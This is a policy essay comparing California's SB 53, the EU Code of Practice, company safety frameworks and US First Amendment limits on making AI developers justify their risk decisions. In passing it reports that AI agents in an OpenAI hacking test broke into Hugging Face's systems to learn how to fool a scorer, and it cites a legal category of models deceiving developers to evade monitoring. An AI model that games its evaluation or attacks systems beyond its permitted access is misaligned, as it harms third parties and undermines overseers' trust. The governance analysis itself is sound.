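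Better tests would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what risk is acceptable. Keeping the justification inside the company also leaves out others who bear the risk. Hugging Face bore part of the risk of OpenAI's tests, but nobody on a list of OpenAI executives represents Hugging Face. Publishing the accepted level of risk would at least let such companies object before a run begins.

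### Rules for other developers

OpenAI says any frontier training run should require structured documentation, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes OpenAI's guidelines as a proposal for companies in general. A developer that adopts them alone risks falling behind. OpenAI's 2025 framework addresses a similar problem in discussing what to do if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

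In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

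Someone would have to compare the developers' arguments to hold them to a common standard. Two companies could have equally capable models and both declare their safeguards adequate, while one tolerated ten times as much risk. Reviewers inside each company would not notice this difference, because they see only their own company's safety case. A standards body could notice it if it received the full safety cases, even if the public did not, but from the companies' verdicts alone it would learn little more than the public knows now.

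## What California and the European Union require

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own policies behind their Risk Reports and safety cases, but governments have started to set rules that developers cannot change on their own. In July 2025, the European Union (EU) released its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can use the Code's chapter on safety and security to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53.

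SB 53 is almost entirely a disclosure requirement. The Code also clearly requires justification, but the developer must give its reasons to a regulator, not the public.

### The duties side by side

SB 53 covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

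CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs it must still comply with the AI Act, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that it has complied. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office.

| Duty | SB 53 | Kind | EU Code | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, and explain material changes within 30 days | Disclosure, with justification of changes | Send it to the AI Office, with reasons for the criteria that make a risk acceptable | Both |
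| Report at release | Publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Disclosure | Send the AI Office the test results and a detailed argument that the risk is acceptable | Both |
| Summary of risk assessments | Send the state a confidential summary on internal use, normally every three months | Disclosure | Publish a summary of the report if this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | Disclosure |
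| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclosure | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Disclosure |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Disclosure | No separate ban | None |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Applies to all the duties above | None in the Code, but the Commission enforces the AI Act | None |

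SB 53 requires a developer to give reasons when it changes its framework or redacts a published document, and to say why an incident qualifies when it reports one. It does not require the developer to give its reasons for releasing a model. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to deploy, but this describes only the procedure. For a particular model, the developer can publish a summary of its tests and the verdict "below the threshold" without explaining how the test results support that verdict.

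The ban on misleading statements gives California some control over the reasons developers choose to publish, but it is easier to enforce against factual claims. The attorney general would struggle to prove that an unquantified rating such as "very low" was false. It would be simpler to prove a factual error, such as Anthropic's listing of its biological-weapons filters as a safeguard while they were off for many contractor chats. SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a case about the filters would probably depend on whether Anthropic should have checked them. A cautious company might also respond to the ban by publishing fewer arguments, because an unpublished argument cannot mislead anyone.

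According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the state's act required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final act does not require these audits. Other late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the risk assessments for internal use confidential, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

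### The EU's "reasons for proceeding"

Before a developer puts a model on the European market, the Code requires it to write a Model Report. One part of the report, headed "Reasons for proceeding", must contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks from the model are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold
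- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or anyone else outside the company influenced the decision.

The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full capabilities. Bowen and colleagues similarly demand test results with and without safeguards. The Code therefore requires evidence about the residual risk and the reasons for accepting that risk.

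The invented network test from the first section illustrates how the Code differs from SB 53. The model failed in all 100 attempts to break in. Under SB 53, the developer could publish a summary of the test and conclude that the model was below its threshold. Under the Code, it would also have to explain to the AI Office why a success rate that could be as high as 3% was acceptable. If it had set its limit at 5%, it would have to defend that limit and show that a margin of two percentage points was enough to allow for weak prompting, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail. It would also have to say what would overturn the argument, such as giving the model a new hacking tool. Barrett and colleagues found much of this missing from DeepMind's safety case.

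The Code also lets a developer send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. But the developer must immediately send an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. The test details can therefore come after the justification, which is roughly the opposite of what Anthropic did in public with Mythos 5.

The justification affects whether a signatory can proceed, because signatories agree to do so only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. A developer that used the argument about relative contribution to risk in Anthropic's policy would have to persuade the AI Office that a small addition to a large danger is acceptable.

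The Code sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Each developer writes its own criteria, usually a series of risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers can still express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. They could therefore apply very different standards, but the AI Office would receive all their reports and could ask about the differences.

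### What a regulator can be told

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. For every relevant test, the developer has to include at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out, and more if the AI Office asks. It must describe the limitations of its safeguards, how it protects the model from theft, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also report what access and resources the evaluators had, a point on which Staufer and colleagues found that published evaluations were especially weak. (Anka Reuel, a co-author of *Audit Cards*, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.)

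A developer could not safely publish all of this, because attackers could exploit a list of gaps in the safeguards and competitors could learn the developer's plans. The public summary therefore needs to contain only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not list the reasons for proceeding among the summary's required contents.

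A developer can give a confidential reader answers that it would have good reason not to give in public. For instance, the AI Office could ask Anthropic to name the "few areas" in which Mythos 5 might replace a world-class expert, and could check the verdict on novel biological weapons with specialists. Naming those areas in public could help someone build such a weapon.

Confidentiality also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. If DeepMind had sent its safety case only to the AI Office, the office's staff would have had to find the weak assumption about employees that outside engineers challenged. A better public summary would include the main steps of the argument and leave out the dangerous details.

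California has confidential channels too, but developers send less through them. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the reports, gets a summary of the risks from internal use but not the underlying assessment. Incident reports, which are also exempt from public records requests, need only give the date, a "short and plain" description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Under the Code, developers must eventually analyse the root cause as well, including which safeguards failed and any pattern of near misses. From 2027, the Californian office will publish an annual summary of incidents with identifying details removed.

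### OpenAI's answer to both

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer framework it prepares under the Code. When it published the summary on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for how it managed the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

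OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has no comparable tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

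OpenAI will not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. In judging that risk, it considers the scale and probability of the harm, the strength of the safeguards, and a safety margin. It treats the abilities it finds in testing as a minimum, because better tools or prompts could reveal more. It has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. These principles are sensible, but the public document gives no figure for the risk OpenAI would accept. The document describes the decision about a threshold as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider could not predict from that description which model OpenAI would hold back.

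In wording very close to the Code's, OpenAI also promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that justification. The same document is OpenAI's framework in California, so the promise may have legal force there too. Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for not complying with its own framework. The attorney general could therefore argue that OpenAI must write the justification, even though California law does not itself require one. He probably could not make the company publish it, because OpenAI promises only to document it.

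OpenAI uses one document to report on a model under both California's and the EU's rules, and says that the EU's Model Report is what California calls a transparency report. But only the European report must give reasons for proceeding. OpenAI also publishes details in its system cards, where outsiders can see how much of its reasoning it makes public. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, refers to a safety bar but does not give its level.

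OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A justification is most useful if it reaches the people who decide whether to train or release a model, and they may not sit on that board.

### Enforcement so far

The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in California's SB 53. The state said the breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during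 a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking, not deception, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a scorer, so the breach arguably came close to fitting this category.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

For serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the Code requires a developer to send its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July, assuming the Code applied to a test that mainly used an unreleased model. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The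 developer must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report does not have to contain the root cause, so developers don't have to publish an explanation before they have a good one.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to tell how strictly the AI Office will judge a weak justification.

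California eventually sued OpenAI, on 16 November, but apparently not under SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, but none under the new law. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI chose a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The office also says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its safeguards.

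However the court rules, the state's main complaint is about a decision that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to explain to anyone before the tests began. If OpenAI had been required to write down why the environment was safe enough, Bonta's office could now compare that explanation with what the company knew.

Even where SB 53 applies, the penalties are small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Several violations would cost more, but a large developer probably has more to fear from the publicity.

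Federal law leaves a similar gap. CNA reported in September that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour leads to a data breach, affects investors or harms consumers. OpenAI has proposed ways to fill part of the gap. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the following month, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into. He also said developers should have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", which would be a narrower justification requirement than the Code's.

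### What New York and Illinois will add

SB 53 has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News and the legal website Mondaq. As signed in December 2025, the act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The register identifies which developers must report, but neither it nor the shorter deadline gives the state a developer's reasons for a release.

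Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, whose value depends on what the auditors have to judge. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, as in California's abandoned draft, could approve a company that perfectly followed a weak one. Redwood Research made this objection to compliance reports in general. A compliance audit would still be better than the developer's own word. It could have found, for instance, that Anthropic's filters were off, a fact that only someone with access could check.

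California may also help supply the auditors. By September its legislature had passed SB 813, which would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported both but would prefer federal requirements for technical assessments.

### Anthropic's change of position

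Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed only disclosure requirements. The largest developers would have to publish a framework, certify that they were following it, and summarise their tests, results and safeguards in a system card. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which would also let existing whistleblower laws protect employees who reported it. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would do harm because testing methods become outdated within months. It hoped that disclosure would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they needed further regulation.

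By October 2026 Anthropic wanted stricter requirements. Its draft bill would still require developers to publish their findings, but would also make them let independent evaluators routinely review their models, a spokesperson told The Business Times. The bill would let the federal government "block or deter" dangerous releases of the most powerful models. The thresholds for blocking a release are almost the same as those that define catastrophic risk in SB 53, where they mainly determine what a developer must report on.

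The bill still does not appear to require a justification. As reported, the government would have to determine that a model posed an imminent risk, and the developer would not have to show that the model was safe. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the government, which has less information than the developer. This could reward poor testing, as in the invented comparison of two companies in the section on Redwood's proposal. Independent evaluators could correct this if they chose their own tests and had enough access.

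"Imminent" is also a demanding standard. A government that agreed with Anthropic that the risk of new weapons from Mythos 5 was "low" could hardly call the danger imminent, even if it thought the benefits of release didn't justify the risk. Under the Code, the same release would depend on whether Anthropic could justify the risk as acceptable.

A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers for evidence that they were taking precautions under a "duty of care", CNA reports. This could be closer to the EU's approach than Anthropic's bill is, depending on how much evidence the secretary asked for. President Trump's administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight, according to The Business Times.

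### Who decides whether the reasons are good enough

No one in California is responsible for deciding whether a developer's evidence is sufficient. The attorney general can act against a missing document, a false statement or a broken promise, but not against a weak argument that a developer honestly believes. Ziosi describes the state's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report says that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Even then, someone would still have to decide whether the verified evidence was sufficient.

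In Europe the AI Office has to do this, starting from the developer's own criteria. It could reject criteria that were vague or far looser than a competitor's, but the Code contains no figure it could cite. Unless the Office had staff who could build a counter-argument, it would be in a similar position to the offshore regulator Leveson described, which depended on companies' own risk calculations.

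Developers may set the common standard themselves, through the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Lehane promised in September that OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards, starting with how they monitor their models. He said these would complement mandatory rules, not replace them.

The new body could influence the law even if its standards were voluntary. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The Code defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. If three of the leading developers agreed on a limit for residual risk, regulators could compare each company's justification with it, which neither text lets them do now. But the companies would be writing the standard for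 judging their own decisions, and they would all benefit if it were lenient. A standards body with independent members, or one that had to publish its reasons for each limit, would deserve more trust.

Finding independent people will be difficult, because few have the necessary expertise and AI companies want to hire them too. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53. Another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI.

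## A facts-only label and the limits US courts set

Some investors think governments should ask AI developers for less than California and the EU do. In *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in start-ups, Perault proposes that the law require only a short fact sheet with each new model. He argues that the sheet would cost small companies little, help people choose a model, and survive a court challenge. If US courts treat requirements to disclose facts differently from requirements to give reasons, American legislators may not be free to demand a justification.

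### Six facts

The sheet could contain:

- the date at which the model's knowledge ends
- its release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- scores on objective, standardised benchmarks, if these are well established and easy to produce.

Only developers of base models would have to publish the label. Start-ups that adapt someone else's model would be exempt because they often don't know how the original developer trained it. Developers could still choose to publish system cards and safety policies.

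Perault argues that compulsory disclosure is costly because a mistake can lead to penalties, so a company has to check everything it files. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, but a start-up may have none and could face different rules in every state. This is a good objection to rules that cover every company, but a much weaker one to SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from most of its duties.

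Andreessen Horowitz stands to gain if the companies it funds have fewer duties. Perault is open about wanting to help start-ups, but he judges transparency mainly by its value to people who use AI products, although others bear some of the risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which they could have done whether or not Hugging Face used them. All six items on the sheet could be accurate for a model that had just done this. A label for Mythos 5 would have given its release date and some scores, but nothing about biological weapons.

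### Three disclosure fallacies

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common faults in laws that require developers to disclose their training data. Safety documents can have the same faults.

The first is a specification gap, in which a law requires information that cannot serve the law's purpose. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. An author cannot learn from a "yes" whether a developer used her book. She would need a way to search the data, which no current policy requires. Perault's label would help buyers, but it would have a specification gap if legislators offered it as a response to catastrophic risk. A longer list of test results would have the same gap if the purpose was to find out why a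 developer had accepted a risk.

Disclosure rules are hard to enforce when nobody checks the disclosures. Enforcement has been weak for nutrition labels, which campaigners for AI labels often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless abandoned random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, which has penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Perault's label does well here because anyone can check a release date or try out a language, but benchmark scores are harder to verify, as Simula found with Anthropic's card.

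Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call an impact gap. Americans who take out federal home loans face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do little to curb predatory lending. When the law began to require labels for sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies are less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting an allergen than for missing one. An AI developer could protect itself in the same way by listing every conceivable danger in a system card, but readers would then learn little about the dangers that worried its staff.

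A six-item label avoids overwhelming its readers. Shen and colleagues suggest another way to do this, by writing detailed disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them for everyone else. This approach suits safety documents better. Few customers will read 300 pages about Mythos 5, but CAISS did, and its criticism reached people who hadn't read them.

### How US courts treat compelled statements

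The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects both the right to speak and the right to stay silent, for companies as well as individuals. Courts therefore review laws that force companies to disclose information, even purely factual information. How strictly they do so depends largely on whether they consider the disclosure commercial speech, usually defined as speech that only proposes a commercial transaction. In close cases, judges also ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

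Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three standards:

| Standard | Usual application to compelled speech | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | It is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial statements | It directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary |
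| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial statements whose content the law dictates | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court considered a rule requiring lawyers' advertisements to disclose certain information about fees. Most disclosure laws survive the test the Court applied, whereas few laws of any kind survive strict scrutiny.

A statement about science can be too controversial for *Zauderer*'s lenient test. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied the test to a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. But courts later struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a law that made every developer print the same warning would probably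 be vulnerable. Two Californian cases suggest that a justification requirement may be vulnerable too, even though it lets the developer give its own view.

### Two laws that asked for opinions

The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law to protect children online. Before offering a service that children were likely to use, a company had to assess in writing whether the service could harm them, for example by exposing them to harmful content. It then had to plan how to reduce the risks, and give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request.

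The court held that requiring companies to write these assessments probably violated the First Amendment. A company could not estimate how likely children were to see harmful material without first deciding what was harmful, which is a contested question. The law also made companies act as censors for the state. California replied that the assessments were confidential, but the court said confidentiality did not remove the constitutional problem.

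Three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned AB 587. The law required large social media platforms to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined six categories of content, such as hate speech and disinformation. They also had to describe their policies on these categories and report how many posts they had flagged and removed.

The court accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but said that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". It applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting duty probably failed, because the state could inform consumers in less intrusive ways, such as requiring platforms to disclose a sample of the posts they had removed without explaining why. The court did not say whether that rule would be constitutional, but its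 example comes close to the distinction between requiring disclosure and requiring justification.

Perault overstates the importance of these cases. He writes that the second ruling blocked a law requiring platforms to post their terms of service, but X had not appealed that requirement, and the court left several other duties undecided. Both decisions were also preliminary rulings on whether the challengers were likely to win.

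In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the same three Ninth Circuit judges lifted an injunction against the child-safety law as a whole, though the duty to write assessments was not at issue and remained blocked. They lifted the injunction because NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, had not shown the full range of situations the law covered. An AI developer that challenged all of SB 53 at once would face the same difficulty. A duty to justify every release would be easier to challenge, because it would raise much the same issue for every developer, as the duty to write assessments did in 2024 for the businesses it covered.

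### A score, a threshold and an acceptable risk

None of these rulings concerns an AI safety document, so applying them to one takes some inference. The invented network test from the first section produces three kinds of statement that a law might require.

"The model failed in all 100 attempts" is the easiest statement to defend because it is a fact about a product. But courts may not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test even to facts. In the main case on an AI transparency law so far, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block AB 2013, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. He thought summaries of training data were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he noted that nothing in the law indicated a plan to "regulate or censor models" based on their data. Yet he applied the stricter *Central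 Hudson* test, partly because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He also said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

xAI has appealed. CAIDP, which supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*). The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, also sided with California in a brief, where it argued that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). xAI's second constitutional claim concerns facts more than reasons. Sokhansanj (2026) reports in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the company accuses the state of violating the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets.

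Bernal's reasoning would be harder to apply to a model that is not for sale. An internal research model accounted for most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no customer was deciding whether to buy it. California might need another reason to treat a report on such a model as commercial speech, although the public has at least as much interest in reading it as in reading a report on a model for sale.

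"The model is below our threshold" can be a fact or an opinion, depending on the threshold. Anyone can check a test result against a threshold of five successes in 100 attempts. But whether a model can replace a world-class expert, the threshold in Anthropic's policy on new biological weapons, depends on disputed judgements. A state that required a company to disclose its answer could argue that it was only asking what the company had already concluded. California made a similar argument in *X Corp.*, and the Ninth Circuit called the point "immaterial or at least non-dispositive".

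Of the three statements, "The risk is acceptable" is the most open to a First Amendment challenge, because it is an opinion about how much danger the company may impose on other people. A US version of the EU Code's "reasons for proceeding" would have to include it. Sending the reasons only to a regulator would not avoid First Amendment review, given what the court said in 2024 about confidential assessments.

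There are also good arguments on the other side. Both 2024 cases were about what people should be allowed to say or see online. An estimate of whether a model can break into a network is closer to engineering, though a developer might reply that a model's answers are speech too. In the child-safety case, the Ninth Circuit objected that companies had to go "beyond opining about their products", which suggests that it might treat an opinion about a product's own safety differently. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have applied the lenient test to a rule that companies explain why they buy back their own shares. That rule is the closest precedent for a justification requirement because it required a reason for a business decision.

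A justification requirement might even survive strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is a more compelling aim than informing social media users, and in *X Corp.* the state did not argue that its law could pass the test. But California would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work, so the court would have to decide whether requiring only facts would be enough. The state could cite DeepMind's safety case, in which the weakest assumption was about employees and did not appear in any test score. A developer could cite Redwood Research, which thinks readers should judge the danger from the evidence rather than the company's argument.

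Legislators might avoid the problem by regulating what developers do instead of what they say. Courts are more tolerant of compelled speech that is "plainly incidental" to a rule about conduct. If a developer needed a permit to release a model, a safety argument required in the application might qualify. A permit requirement would be a much heavier form of regulation than a duty to publish reasons, so the First Amendment could lead a determined legislature to take more control over developers.

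For laws that only require disclosure, Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect those facts to a product where possible, and avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed issue. SB 53 mostly fits this advice, for example by letting each developer choose its own thresholds. But it also requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, a category the state defined, and a challenger would probably target that requirement first. The First Amendment limits only the government, so Anthropic and OpenAI can still publish their reasons voluntarily.

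### Stated reasons as evidence in court

A company's lawyers may still advise against it. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, warn that people may compare the records that AI transparency laws require with what a company tells investors, customers and the public. If the accounts differ, the company risks a lawsuit or an investigation.

Factual disclosures alone can create this risk. An investor could compare Anthropic's admission about its biological-weapons filters with the company's earlier description of its safeguards. Shen and colleagues point out that obeying AB 2013 can expose a developer to copyright and privacy claims, so it may be rational to disclose too little and risk the penalty. If an honest summary raised the chance of losing a $100 million copyright case by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $1 million, or 400 times the maximum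 penalty for a single violation.

Written reasons can also be evidence that a company knew about a danger and accepted it. If one of OpenAI's training runs caused harm, the dissent from its safety case could be the first document the victim's lawyers asked for. An employee who knows this may write a vaguer dissent.

However, writing less would not remove all the evidence. A court could consider the emails in which two OpenAI employees warned of poor monitoring, whether or not the company wrote safety cases. A company that has a record of the warning but no record of why it continued may look worse than one that has both.

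*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. American courts often judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the rest of an industry did less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat inadequately equipped because it lacked a working radio receiver. Such receivers were not yet common, but one cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that can show how it weighed a precaution can more easily argue that it acted reasonably. Kierans and colleagues want companies to document their decisions about risk and the reasons for them, which is a form of justification.

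In an invented example, a company writes a memo rejecting a $2 million monitoring system as too expensive. The system would reduce the chance of a break-in by one percentage point. If a break-in would cause $500 million in damage, the system would save an expected $5 million (0.01 × $500 million), and the memo would help the victims' case. If the damage would be $100 million, the expected saving is only $1 million, and the memo would help the company's case. But the company has to estimate the damage in advance, and a court will read the memo after something has gone wrong.

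The evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure. They also credit aviation's documentation rules with making liability less uncertain. However, US law caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, so an AI developer without such a cap could lose more from a damaging document.

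If Kierans and colleagues are right, careful developers already have an incentive to write down their reasoning, but careless ones are discouraged from doing so. Legislators could respond by requiring written reasons but restricting their use in lawsuits. California's child-safety law took a similar approach, keeping the assessments confidential and privileged even after the state received them. Such a restriction would make candour less risky for developers, but it could deprive people harmed by a decision of the best evidence of why the company made it.
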